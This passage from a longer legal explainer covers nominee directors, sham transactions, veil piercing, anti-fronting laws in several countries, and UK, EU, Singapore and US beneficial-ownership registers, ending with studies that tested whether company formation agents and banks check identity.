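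The judges then held Conticorp and three Ortega brothers liable for procuring and assisting Mr Taylor's breaches. The Privy Council's press summary gives the amount as $190.7 million, subject to correction by the parties. Lawyers call this kind of liability dishonest assistance. The claimant must prove that a director broke a duty of loyalty or trust, that the defendant brought this about or helped, and that the defendant acted dishonestly. The court works out what the defendant actually knew, then judges the defendant's conduct by ordinary standards of honesty, even if the defendant's own standards were lower.

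Dishonest assistance gives Alder's liquidator another possible claim against Mr Voss. A single transaction can be enough, so the liquidator need not show a habit of obedience, as he must to prove that someone was a shadow director. The brothers argued that they had acted only as officers of Conticorp, which resembles the argument that succeeded for Mr Holland in the Paycheck case. It failed here because a person can help a director to break his duty while acting as an officer of another company, and both that person and the company may then be liable. The fund also did not have to pierce the corporate veil or show that Bahamian law recognised shadow directors.

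However, the liquidator would have to prove dishonesty, which he need not do for wrongful trading. He would also need evidence of who gave the order. The fund had the letter of July 1995, a good deal of other paperwork and Mr Taylor, whom its side called as a witness. Mr Taylor was not among those the Privy Council ordered to pay.

The Ortegas argued that the letter had validly limited Mr Taylor's powers, but Luis Ortega had accepted in evidence that it could not bind Mr Taylor to act against the fund's interests. The judges noted that if the letter had been binding, a Bahamian statute would have placed a director's duties directly on the people who imposed the restriction.

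### The nominee trade on Sark

Despite these duties, residents of Sark turned nominee directorships into a local industry. Andrew Edwards, a former Treasury official, examined the trade in his 1998 review of the Channel Islands' finance business for the British government. The Irish Times' *Report urges Channel Islands to tighten rules* reports his finding that Sark's 575 people held around 15,000 directorships between them, with three residents holding between 1,600 and 3,000 each. The Independent wrote of 23,000 companies, so both totals are best treated as approximate.

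Sark residents used to meet visitors off the ferry and offer themselves as directors. By the late 1990s they were more discreet. In The Irish Times' *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner*, Mr Brannam, chairman of the islanders' trade association, said that members took clients only from banks, accountants and similar firms, which were expected to say what each company was for. He estimated that a typical resident earned £20,000 to £40,000 a year from the business.

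*Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reports that Philip Croshaw, who was not a member of the association, had been involved with 3,378 companies by January 1999, and that each paid him between £50 and £400 for the use of his name. Taking on that many directorships was legal, but giving each company one hour a year would have taken him more than 400 eight-hour days.

Some of the companies later failed. Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car hire firm, went into compulsory liquidation with debts of £570,000. The Department of Trade and Industry alleged that Mr Croshaw had acted as a front for its real director, a man whom a court had already disqualified. Mr Croshaw offered no defence, and in January 1999 the High Court in Manchester disqualified him from acting as a director of any UK company. Piggott writes that the court also dealt with five offences Mr Croshaw had committed as a director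 of a chemicals company, although he had known nothing about what that company did. In June a Guernsey court also disqualified him, at the request of the island's financial regulator.

The Manchester ruling frightened the other islanders. One Sark director told Piggott that the number of people in the business had fallen below 100. Guernsey, which regulates finance on Sark, was preparing a licensing system to screen anyone who provided directors as a business, and Mr Brannam expected fewer than 30 directors to be left by the time it took effect. Ireland was also working on a law. The Irish Times' *Lark in the Sark targeted* reported that Sark residents regularly appeared on the boards of the about 40,000 non-resident companies registered in Ireland.

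Mr Brannam had warned that the business would move elsewhere, and he was largely right. In 2012 Guernsey Press' *Half-brother of Olympic gold medallist accused of being 'sham director'* summarised a Guardian investigation that had found former Sark residents around the world still selling the same service. The newspaper said they had left after Guernsey legislated. ICIJ found one operation linked to eight people who between them had held directorships of 1,830 companies in the British Virgin Islands and 3,613 in the UK. The authorities had ended the trade on one island without reducing demand for it. Disqualifying Mr Croshaw did not by itself reveal who was behind his thousands of other companies.

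### When a straw owner's papers are a sham

Suppose Mr Voss owes money personally and his creditor wants the Alder shares. Ms Reed produces a document recording that Mr Voss gave them to her two years ago. The creditor can take the shares if he proves that the document is a sham, meaning that the parties never intended to carry out the transaction it records.

The leading English case is *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967). Mr Snook was buying a sports car on instalments and wanted to raise cash on it. He signed papers, arranged by an intermediary, that made it look as though he was hiring the car from a new finance company. When he fell behind with payments, that company took the car, and he argued that the papers were a sham.

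Lord Justice Diplock defined a sham as acts or documents by which the parties intend to mislead outsiders or the court about the legal rights between them. All the parties must share that intention. Mr Snook lost because the finance company had taken no part in any pretence; it had believed the papers and paid out money relying on them.

This requirement protects people who rely in good faith on what others sign. It also makes the case harder for Mr Voss's creditor, who must prove what both Mr Voss and Ms Reed intended. Showing that the gift was artificial or foolish is not enough. If Mr Voss really gave her the shares in the hope that she would look after him later, they are hers. Other rules, such as those on transfers made to defeat creditors, may let a court undo the gift, but they treat it as a real one.

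A typical nominee shareholding isn't a sham either. In her declaration of trust, Ms Reed says that she holds the shares for Mr Voss, and both of them mean it. The document is secret but accurate, and if the creditor gets hold of it, he will rely on it rather than challenge it.

Later judges have made the requirement easier to meet where one party signs whatever the other hands over. In *Midland Bank v Wyatt*, a businessman signed a deed that gave his interest in the family home to his wife and daughters. He put the deed in a safe and kept treating the house as his own, including when he borrowed money. His wife had signed the deed without understanding it. The judge held that a transaction can still be a sham if one party goes along with it and neither knows nor cares what she is signing. So if Ms Reed signs everything without reading it, her ignorance may help the creditor.

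A court can sometimes reach the controller by reading the documents closely. In 2017 the High Court considered five New Zealand trusts that held assets for the Russian banker Sergei Pugachev and his family. The deeds gave Pugachev such wide powers that the judge concluded he had never really parted with the property. The judge said he would otherwise have found the trusts to be shams. People who write down their control in detail to guard against a disloyal nominee risk a similar finding.

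### Concealing ownership and evading a duty

A controller can also use a company as his straw owner. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources*, a divorce case in which a wife recovered houses held by her husband's companies, Lord Sumption considered when a court may disregard the company altogether. He thought earlier judges had used "piercing the corporate veil" to mean two different things.

The first is concealment, where someone uses a company to hide who is really acting or who really owns an asset. A court that looks behind the company is only establishing the facts, and Lord Sumption called the principle "legally banal". If the evidence shows that the company holds a house on trust for Mr Voss, the court enforces the trust, as it would if Ms Reed were the trustee.

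The second is evasion, where someone who already owes a legal duty deliberately puts a company in the way so that nobody can enforce it. Here a court may go further and deprive him of the advantage of the company's separate legal personality. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), a former managing director who had promised not to take his old employer's customers competed through a company whose shares were in other people's names. The court stopped both him and the company.

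Mr Prest's behaviour did not fit the second description. He had hidden a great deal, but the companies had owned the houses since long before the marriage broke down. He had not moved the houses to defeat a claim by his wife, so she had to rely on a trust.

Some of the judges were not sure that two categories would cover every case, and Lady Hale, with whom Lord Wilson agreed, doubted whether all the earlier decisions fitted neatly into them. Most of the judges agreed that piercing the veil should be rare. A court will not usually do it if an ordinary remedy, such as a trust, gives the claimant what he needs.

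The order of events therefore matters to Mr Voss. If he has already contracted to deliver a particular machine to a supplier and transfers it to Alder to avoid doing so, a court can order Alder to deliver it. If Alder bought the machine with its own money before he made any promise, he has not evaded any obligation, even if nobody knows that he runs the company. A creditor can prove who controls a company and still find that the controller owes him nothing.

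### The German distinction

German law codifies a similar idea. Under section 117 of the Civil Code, a declaration is void if one party makes it to another only for appearance and the other agrees to this. If the pretence hides a different transaction, the rules for the hidden transaction apply. Two people who understate the price in a land contract to save tax cannot hold each other to that price, since neither meant it.

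A straw-man transaction is usually valid, however, because the parties need it to have legal effect. Suppose a bank refuses to lend to Mr Voss because of his debts, and Ms Reed borrows the money for him in her own name. The arrangement only works if she really becomes the borrower, so she has to repay the bank even if it knew that Mr Voss would spend the money. She may be able to recover the money from him, but that doesn't affect her debt to the bank. The loan would be void as a sham if the bank had agreed with her that she would never be liable.

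An English court would probably hold Ms Reed to the loan as well. The German distinction shows that a straw man's obligations can be genuine even though his purpose is to conceal somebody. The straw man's liability depends on what he and the other party agreed to, and nobody has to identify the person behind him to enforce it. If a man whom German regulators consider unfit to trade runs his business under someone else's name, they can ban both him and his straw man from trading.

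### Laws that punish fronting itself

None of these rules makes it a crime merely to lend someone your name, but statutes in India, the Philippines, Thailand and Saudi Arabia do in some circumstances. The last three countries' laws mainly aim to keep foreigners from owning property or running businesses that are closed to them. India's law also applies to its own citizens and mainly targets untaxed and corrupt money.

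The Indian law is the Prohibition of Benami Property Transactions Act 1988, which Parliament largely rewrote in 2016. "Benami" means roughly "without a name". In the usual benami transaction, one person pays for property and another holds it for the payer's benefit. The Act exempts some ordinary arrangements, such as buying a home in a spouse's name with money from known sources, as well as trustees and others who hold property in a position of trust.

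Both the front and the person behind him commit an offence if they enter into a benami transaction to defeat a law or avoid paying taxes or creditors. They face one to seven years in prison, and the court can add a fine of up to a quarter of the property's market value. The government can also confiscate the property. Another section bars the real owner from suing the front to recover the property, so he risks losing it to a disloyal nominee.

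The definition includes some cases in which nobody knows who the real owner is. One clause applies where "the person providing the consideration", meaning the payment, "is not traceable or is fictitious". Under this clause, officials can proceed against the property without showing, as they normally would have to, that a particular person paid for it and was meant to benefit from it. The Act similarly defines a beneficial owner as a person for whose benefit someone holds the property, "whether his identity is known or not".

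The clause could be hard on an honest owner. Someone who bought a flat with help from a relative abroad, and has since lost touch with him and thrown away the bank records, might struggle to show where the money came from. The holder can put his case to the adjudicating authority before it decides whether the property is benami, and he can appeal, but officials may freeze his right to sell it in the meantime.

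In *Union of India v Ganpati Dealcom*, in August 2022, India's Supreme Court struck down the Act's original 1988 provisions on punishment and confiscation, and held that the 2016 amendments did not apply to earlier transactions. In October 2024 it recalled that judgment and ordered a fresh hearing, because the parties had not properly argued whether the old provisions were constitutional. The recall reopened the question of whether the amended Act can apply to property that people acquired before 1 November 2016, when the amendments took effect. Neither decision struck down the clause on untraceable payers, which is part of the 2016 amendments.

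Philippine law reserves land and some industries for citizens, or for companies in which citizens hold a minimum share. Under the Anti-Dummy Law, which dates from 1936, a citizen who lets a foreigner use his name or citizenship to get round these limits faces five to fifteen years in prison, and so does the foreigner who profits. The fine must be at least the value of the right they wrongly obtained. The law also restricts foreigners from helping to manage or control a reserved business, even if the ownership on paper is correct. Mr Voss could therefore break it without having any claim to Ms Reed's shares.

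Thailand's Foreign Business Act of 1999 is narrower. It punishes Thais who hold shares so that foreigners can run a restricted business, and the foreigners who let them do it. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of 100,000 to 1,000,000 baht, or both. The court also orders the arrangement to stop and can fine people for each day it continues. But under the Act, whether a company is foreign depends mainly on who owns its share capital. A foreigner can lawfully hold 49 per cent of the shares and most of the votes, provided that the Thai shareholders are genuine investors. An obvious check is whether a shareholder who works as a driver or housekeeper could have afforded the shares.

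Saudi Arabia replaced its law against commercial concealment in 2020. The main offence is an arrangement in which a licence holder lets a non-Saudi use the licence to run a business that the non-Saudi is not licensed to run. Each of them can receive up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million riyals, and the court can confiscate the proceeds. The law also bars a business from giving a non-Saudi unlawful means of running it with complete freedom, which could cover a general power of attorney or sole access to the bank account. The government first gave people until early 2022 to correct their arrangements without punishment.

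### Pursuing the controller or frightening the front

The English approach makes the front answer for what she did and then tries to reach the person who gave the orders. Its advantage is that the loss can fall on someone who made the decisions and has money. A judgment for $190.7 million against Mr Taylor, whose fee was $2,500 a year, would have been worth almost nothing. But the approach depends on evidence that the controller has good reason to destroy. It also usually begins only after a company has failed, since Mr Voss, while he controls Alder, decides whether it sues Ms Reed.

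An anti-fronting law can apply before anyone has lost money, and the front is easy to find. The threat of prison should also make fronts charge more. If Ms Reed faces seven years in prison for a few hundred pounds, she may refuse, or ask questions that Mr Voss would rather not answer. The threat works best on people who understand what they are signing and live where the authorities can reach them. It could not have deterred Governor Ibori's infant child, and a nominee on the other side of the world may never have heard of the law. The severity of a sentence is also a poor guide to how often courts impose it.

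A harsh penalty may even protect the controller. Ms Reed is the person most likely to know who he is, and if talking means confessing to a serious crime, she has a strong reason to stay silent. Philippine and Indian law both address this by giving fronts a way to avoid punishment if they help expose the scheme. A Philippine dummy who voluntarily reports it and helps to convict the others escapes punishment and can receive a share of the fine. In 2024 India gave officials the power to offer immunity to a front, but not to the beneficial owner, in return for full and true disclosure.

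A front may be unable to identify the controller, for example because she dealt only with an agent or with an invented name on an email. Immunity is then useless to the authorities, and so is a claim for dishonest assistance. The controller can still lose his property under India's clause on untraceable payers, but that clause doesn't help if he has no property at stake and only gives orders.

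## Beneficial-ownership registers: who has to be named

A beneficial-ownership register is an official list of the human beings who ultimately own or control companies. Creditors and courts usually look for a hidden controller after something has gone wrong, but a register requires the company to name that person beforehand. The UK has had one since 2016, when *The Register of People with Significant Control Regulations 2016* came into force. UK law calls the people on it persons with significant control, or PSCs.

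A company has to find out who its PSCs are and report them to Companies House, so at Alder, Ms Reed must report Mr Voss. If Alder doesn't ask him, Mr Voss must come forward himself. Companies listed on the main UK stock market are exempt because other rules already make them disclose large shareholdings.

### The five conditions

Under Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006*, an individual is a PSC if he or she meets at least one of these conditions:

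- holding more than 25 per cent of the company's shares;
- holding more than 25 per cent of its voting rights;
- having the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board;
- having the right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or actually exercising it;
- having or exercising such influence or control over a trust, or over a firm that is not a legal person, whose trustees or members meet one of the other conditions.

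Shares that Ms Reed holds as Mr Voss's nominee count as his, not hers. If she has signed a declaration of trust over all her shares, he is a PSC with 100 per cent of Alder, even though the register of members shows only her.

A similar rule applies to rights. If an arrangement allows Ms Reed to vote only as Mr Voss directs, or only with his consent, the votes count as his. An understanding or custom counts as an arrangement, even if a court wouldn't enforce it, provided it has some stability. So if a sister and brother have a settled understanding that she votes as he tells her, he may be a PSC even though she has signed nothing.

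A right that depends on an event counts only once the event has happened, unless the holder can bring it about. If a private lender may replace Alder's board when Alder misses a payment, that right does not count until Alder misses one. An undated resignation letter probably counts at once, because Mr Voss can date it whenever he likes.

### Influence without shares

The fourth condition can apply to a controller with no shares or formal rights. The government explains it in *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), which anyone interpreting the condition must take into account. A person has control if he can direct the company's activities, and significant influence if he can ensure that it generally does what he wants. He does not have to make money from either.

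A right is enough, even if its holder never uses it. Examples include the power to decide alone on the company's business plan, its borrowing or the appointment of its chief executive. A veto over the business plan can also count, but vetoes that only protect a minority investor, such as a veto over winding up the company, probably don't. So an unused power of attorney that lets Mr Voss run Alder could make him a PSC, although it would do little to prove that he was a shadow director.

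Someone who actually exercises significant influence over a company is a person with significant control (PSC), even without any right to exercise it. The guidance covers an outsider who regularly directs or influences "a significant section of the board", and someone the board regularly consults and whose views affect its decisions. It expressly includes shadow directors but is not limited to them. An outsider who controls two directors out of five does not have the governing majority that *Ultraframe* requires of a shadow director, but he may well be a PSC. A founder who has sold most of her shares may well be one too, if the majority shareholders almost always vote as she recommends.

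The test can be wider because meeting it has fewer consequences. A PSC has to appear on the register, but being a PSC does not make him owe directors' duties to Alder or contribute to its debts.

Lawyers, accountants, lenders, suppliers, regulators and directors, including sole directors, do not normally meet the condition through their role alone. Ms Reed is therefore not a PSC merely because she is Alder's only director. This exception does not cover someone whose role differs materially from the usual one, or who has several ways of influencing the company. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns intellectual property that the business needs and uses this to get his way.

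These are judgments of degree, and the company makes them about itself. A director might reasonably be unsure whether a friend she consults before each board meeting belongs on the register, so a director who deliberately left someone off can later claim to have been unsure.

### When there is nobody to name

Many companies have no PSC. In the UK, such a company files a statement that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe that it has no registrable person. A company that believes it has one but can't identify them files a different statement. Other statements cover companies that are still making inquiries, or that have found the person but not confirmed their details. A supplier who looks up Alder can therefore tell whether it claims to have no controller or believes it has one it can't identify.

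The EU will require more under Regulation 2024/1624, which applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. A company that can't find a beneficial owner must say so, justify it, and keep records of how it searched. It must also give the details of all its "senior managing officials", meaning its executive board members and the people responsible for running it day to day.

Banks must do something similar for their customers. According to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), a bank that finds no beneficial owner, or doubts that the person named is the owner, must record that it identified none. It then identifies the senior managers and verifies who they are, unless the checks might alert the customer to its doubts.

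If Alder were a French company and Mr Voss had hidden himself well, the register would still name a human, but it would be Ms Reed, the senior managing official, whose name everyone already had. An official reading the entry would at least learn that nobody had stated that she was the owner.

Both systems accept only human beings as beneficial owners. The UK conditions apply to an "individual" and the EU's to "natural persons". A company can appear in the records as a link in the chain, but whoever traces the chain has to continue until they reach a person or there are no more links to follow.

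### Working through a chain

Suppose X holds 60 per cent of company A, and A holds 30 per cent of company B. Votes are proportional to shares, and there are no side agreements. Is X a beneficial owner of B?

In the UK, the answer depends on whether X has a majority stake in A. A person with a majority of A's votes counts as holding every share that A holds. X has 60 per cent, so X indirectly holds all of A's 30 per cent of B. This is more than 25 per cent, so X is a PSC of B. The result would be the same if X had 51 per cent of A, but with exactly 50 per cent X would indirectly hold nothing, unless X dominated A in some other way.

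B's own filing may still leave X out. *The Companies Act 2006 (Amendment of Part 21A) Regulations 2016* make some people who hold their interest only through other legal entities "non-registrable". If A is an ordinary UK company that has to disclose its own PSCs, B names A, and the reader has to look up A to find X. If A comes from a country without comparable disclosure rules, B has to name X.

The EU's starting point is multiplication. Article 52 of the Regulation sets the threshold at 25 per cent or more and calculates an indirect holding by multiplying the percentages along the chain:

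0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

X therefore has 18 per cent of B, which is below the 25 per cent threshold. But under Article 52 this calculation applies "unless Article 54 applies", and Article 54 does apply here. It covers chains that have control at one level and an ownership interest at another. X controls A through ownership, which requires 50 per cent plus one of the shares or votes, and A has an ownership interest in B, which requires at least 25 per cent. Under Article 54(a), a person who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in B is a beneficial owner of B, so X is a beneficial owner in the EU as well.

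The two systems give different answers when the larger holding is at the bottom of the chain.

| X's share of A | A's share of B | Multiplied | Is X a PSC of B in the UK? | Is X a beneficial owner of B in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | Yes, with 30% | Yes, under Article 54(a) |
| 40% | 70% | 28% | No | Yes, under Article 54(b) |
| 30% | 70% | 21% | No | Yes, under Article 54(b) |
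| 49% | 49% | 24% | No | No |

X owns 40 per cent of A, which is not a majority stake, so UK law does not attribute any of A's shares in B to X. Under Article 54(b), however, X is a beneficial owner of B because X has an ownership interest in A and A controls B.

The UK gap matters little if A is a UK company, because B will name A, and A will name X as the holder of 40 per cent. But suppose A comes from a secretive jurisdiction and its other shareholders each have 20 per cent. B cannot name A, because A discloses nothing, and no individual meets the test. B can truthfully report that it has no registrable person, even though a foreign company owns 70 per cent of it.

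Multiplication is most useful when someone has spread a holding over several chains. In an example from the law firm Hogan Lovells, a person holds 15 per cent of a company through one pair of intermediaries and another 15 per cent through a second pair. These add up to 30 per cent, so the person is a beneficial owner.

Multiplying shareholdings along the chain is new for some countries. The earlier EU directives left it unclear whether to multiply or to trace control up the chain, and someone asked the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, which was right. According to Deloitte Legal, Germany's present rules require more than 50 per cent at each level of the structure and don't allow multiplication. The Euro Banking Association, an industry body, expects the new rules to produce many more beneficial owners for banks to check. It notes in *Managing the Transition into AMLR* (2026) that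 banks often treated ownership and control as alternatives but will now have to test for both in every case.

### Five shareholders with a fifth each

Now suppose Alder has five shareholders with 20 per cent each. None reaches 25 per cent, so nobody is a PSC under the first two conditions, and nobody is a beneficial owner through shareholding in the EU. If no one has any other form of control, Alder has no one to report. If it instead had four shareholders with exactly 25 per cent each, it would still have no one to report in the UK, where the test is "more than 25%", but it would have to report all four in the EU.

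UK law can still require the five to be named if they act together closely enough. If two of them have a "joint arrangement", each counts as holding both stakes, so both are PSCs with 40 per cent. The arrangement must cover all or substantially all of the rights attached to their shares and settle in advance how they will use those rights. An agreement to vote together on one resolution is too narrow to qualify. Talking regularly before meetings doesn't qualify either, unless in practice it decides how both of them vote.

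The EU Regulation treats a majority of the votes as control, even if several people "acting in concert" share it. Three of the five, with 60 per cent of the votes, would meet this test. Two would not, but a bank might still decide that they controlled Alder, because the Regulation also lists voting arrangements among the other possible means of control.

If all five are nominees for Mr Voss, their shares count as his in the UK, and he is a PSC with 100 per cent. In the EU he controls Alder through nominee arrangements, which the Regulation covers whether they are formal or informal. Dividing the shares does not change his legal position, so it helps him only if nobody can show whose they are.

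Lowering the threshold would bring in more small holders. By July 2029 the European Commission has to consider a lower threshold, normally no more than 15 per cent, for types of company with a high risk of money laundering. At 15 per cent all five names would go on the register, but seven equal shareholders would not have to be named, because each would hold only about 14 per cent.

### The international standard and Singapore's nominees

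The international standard, the FATF's Recommendation 24, also sets 25 per cent as the maximum shareholding threshold. Countries may choose their own threshold within that limit according to their risks. They must make sure that their authorities can quickly find out who owns and controls a company. The FATF tightened the standard in March 2022. Companies must hold accurate and up-to-date information on their beneficial owners, and a public body must also hold it, unless the country has another mechanism that works as efficiently. The standard does not require countries to make this information public.

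Recommendation 24 gives countries three options for regulating nominee shareholders and directors, and countries can combine them. They can require nominees to tell the company and the registry that they are nominees and whom they act for. They can license nominees and require them to keep this information for the authorities. Or they can ban nominees.

In the EU, Article 66 of the Regulation requires nominee directors and shareholders to find out who their nominator is and who the nominator's beneficial owners are, and to tell the company, which reports this to the central register. The UK dropped its plan to register nominee directors and relies on the PSC rules to reveal the person behind them.

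Singapore began with registers that companies kept privately. Since 2017 a nominee director there has had to tell the company that he is a nominee and whom he acts for. A director is a nominee if he is accustomed, or under a formal or informal obligation, to follow someone else's directions, instructions or wishes. This is close to the UK's definition of a shadow director, except that the UK defines the person who gives the instructions and Singapore defines the director who follows them. A director who obeys out of habit therefore has to declare it, even if he has signed nothing. Singapore extended the rules to nominee shareholders in 2022 and began to collect the information centrally in 2025. Anyone can now see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see whom he acts for.

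A supplier to Alder would then know that Ms Reed took orders from someone else, and could ask who that was before giving the company credit. The weakness is that she has to report herself. A nominee like Luther Denis in the Seychelles might have been able to name only the agent who sent him the papers.

### The United States exempts its own companies

The United States passed a similar law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021 and later exempted almost every company it covered. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, which kept the information in a database open to investigators, banks and certain other users but not to the public. A company had to report anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of it or exercised substantial control over it. The rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about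 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

Opponents sued in several courts. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, a court blocked the law on 3 December 2024, an appeal court revived it on 23 December, and a different panel of the appeal court suspended it again on 26 December. Another ruling restored the requirement in February 2025. In March, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or domestic companies.

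FinCEN turned this into an interim rule on 26 March 2025, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*, which exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out their American owners. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered.

On 16 December 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act as constitutional. According to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025), the court reasoned that the Act regulates economic activity, which Congress has the power to do. Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* adds that the court rejected a challenge under the Fourth Amendment,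 which protects people against unreasonable searches. The ruling left the Treasury's exemption in place.

On 11 August 2026 FinCEN issued a final rule that made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury called this a victory for common sense and small businesses in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN also said it would delete the data it had already collected about US persons. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that American companies had filed about 15 million reports by the time the exemption began.

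Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) summarises their case: Congress did not allow the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9 per cent of the companies covered, the Treasury did not properly explain the exemption, and the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have sued separately. For now the exemption stands, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has started the deletion.

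The Treasury's point about cost is reasonable, since most of those 32 million companies had nothing to hide and the Treasury expects the exemption to save businesses billions of dollars a year. The prosecutors reply that "law enforcement cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", so the information has to exist before anyone needs it. Without it, they say, investigators must send subpoenas to one bank after another.

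The exemption is odd because it depends on where the company was formed, which the controller can choose. If Mr Voss lived in Moscow and formed Alder in Delaware, Alder would have nothing to report, although he is the kind of foreign owner that companies still covered by the rule must report. The states make the related point that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary. Banks must still ask about certain beneficial owners when a company opens an account, but FinCEN has acknowledged that it must revise that rule too.

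### Who may look at a register

In Europe the main dispute has been over who can see the registers. A 2015 EU directive required member states to set them up, but members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them. A second directive, in 2018, opened the registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this general public access.

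The case came from Luxembourg. One of the people who brought it, the beneficial owner of a property company, argued that publishing his details put him at risk of kidnapping because his work took him to dangerous countries. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious interference with people's privacy, but they thought that giving everyone access went further than was strictly necessary. Anyone could learn about an owner's finances for reasons unrelated to crime, then copy and share the data, leaving the owner with little control over it. The judges also held that the difficulty of defining a legitimate interest was not a good enough reason to stop requiring people to show one. They said that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have such an interest.

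Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their public registers within days. Directive 2024/1640 has since restored the legitimate-interest test in more detail, and member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into law. Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering and related crimes qualify. So does someone about to do business with a company who wants to check that it has no link to such crimes. A register normally has twelve working days to answer a first request. If an owner asks who has looked him up, the register must not identify journalists or campaigners. Transparency International EU, which campaigns for openness, thinks the 2024 package as a whole still strengthens transparency, mainly because it tightens the duties to report and check.

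The privacy argument is strongest for the owners of small private companies. A shopkeeper who owns her business through a company may not want a violent former husband to use the register to find her, and a family with a valuable business may fear extortion. Neither has done anything to invite public scrutiny, and giving their details only to the police and banks would serve most of the register's purpose.

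Supporters of public registers answer that limited liability is a benefit the public gives to people who trade through a company, and that those who deal with the company should be able to find out who is behind it. They also point out that a register can leave out the most dangerous details. The UK, which left the EU before the ruling, still lets anyone search its register for free. It publishes a PSC's month and year of birth but not the day, keeps home addresses private, and can withhold more about people at serious risk of violence or intimidation. The EU judges did not think exceptions for people in danger were enough to save the 2018 rule.

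The British compromise seems better where it is possible, because people often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Under the EU rules, a supplier worried about Alder can explain his interest in it and will probably get an answer. But he can't easily explain an interest in every other company Mr Voss controls, which may be where the unpaid debts are.

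## How well registers and identity checks find the real owner

A public register helps a supplier only if its entries are true, but company registries traditionally filed whatever people sent them. Governments left most of the checking to gatekeepers, especially the agents who form companies for clients. Researchers have tested those agents by posing as customers.

### Asking for an anonymous company

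In 2010 and 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed company formation agents around the world, as they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They found 3,773 agents through Google, nearly half of them American, and sent more than 7,000 emails. Each consultant claimed to want to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send.

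The researchers argued that countries could in practice meet the FATF's standard only if agents checked their customers' identities. They counted an agent as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of photo identification such as a passport, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification.

Most agents never replied. Of those that did, 22 per cent asked for no identification, and about a quarter asked for too little.

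The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see what made agents more careful. Some came from a harmless-looking customer, some from a man who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, and others from a customer with possible links to terrorism. Agents replied less often to the risky customers, but those who answered the man in procurement were less likely than usual to ask for certified documents. One agent told a customer with the terrorist profile that it could form his company anonymously for an extra $25. Mentioning the rules, or the penalties for breaking them, made no difference. Offering to pay extra to break the rules made agents much less likely to ask for certified identification.

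*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) expresses the results as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. If 5 per cent of approaches lead to such an offer, the count is 20. The count was more than 25 in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, whose governments had founded the FATF. Most American agents ignored the emails, but more than 40 per cent of those that answered did not ask for identification.

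### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails and a new list of agents. By then the FATF had revised its rules and the UK had opened its PSC register. The table shows how agents responded in each round, as a share of all approaches.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
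| Wanted certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

The shopping count fell from 11 to 10, so an untraceable company had become slightly easier to buy. Findley and colleagues put little weight on such a small change, because the two lists of agents differed and some firms had left the industry. But the figures show no improvement either. The new ownership registers could hardly have affected them, since the researchers measured demands for identity documents and the registers didn't require any.

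The same paper compares the first round with an index of the laws in force in 2010. Agents in places with stricter laws tended to behave better, with an r² of 0.17, so differences in the law accounted for about a sixth of the variation between places. The paper calls this relationship relatively strong, which seems to overstate it. The United States was the most important exception, because its agents did far worse than its laws would suggest.

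Both rounds tested whether an agent asks for the customer's identity, not whether the agent finds the real owner. If Ms Reed had written to an agent on Mr Voss's behalf and sent a certified copy of her own passport, the researchers would have counted the agent as fully compliant.

### Whether banks check more carefully

A company usually needs a bank account, so a bank has another chance to find the controller. In a separate experiment, reported in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks to open accounts for them. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they formed 12 companies, in places ranging from New Zealand to the Seychelles, and approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries.

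The rules tell banks to look harder at riskier customers. Banks did refuse or ignore companies more often when there were signs of terrorist financing, but otherwise they treated risky and harmless companies much the same. It also made no difference to them whether a company claimed annual revenue of $500,000 or $30 million. Findley and colleagues think habit may explain this better than greed, because a bank that follows a fixed routine won't respond to either risk or reward.

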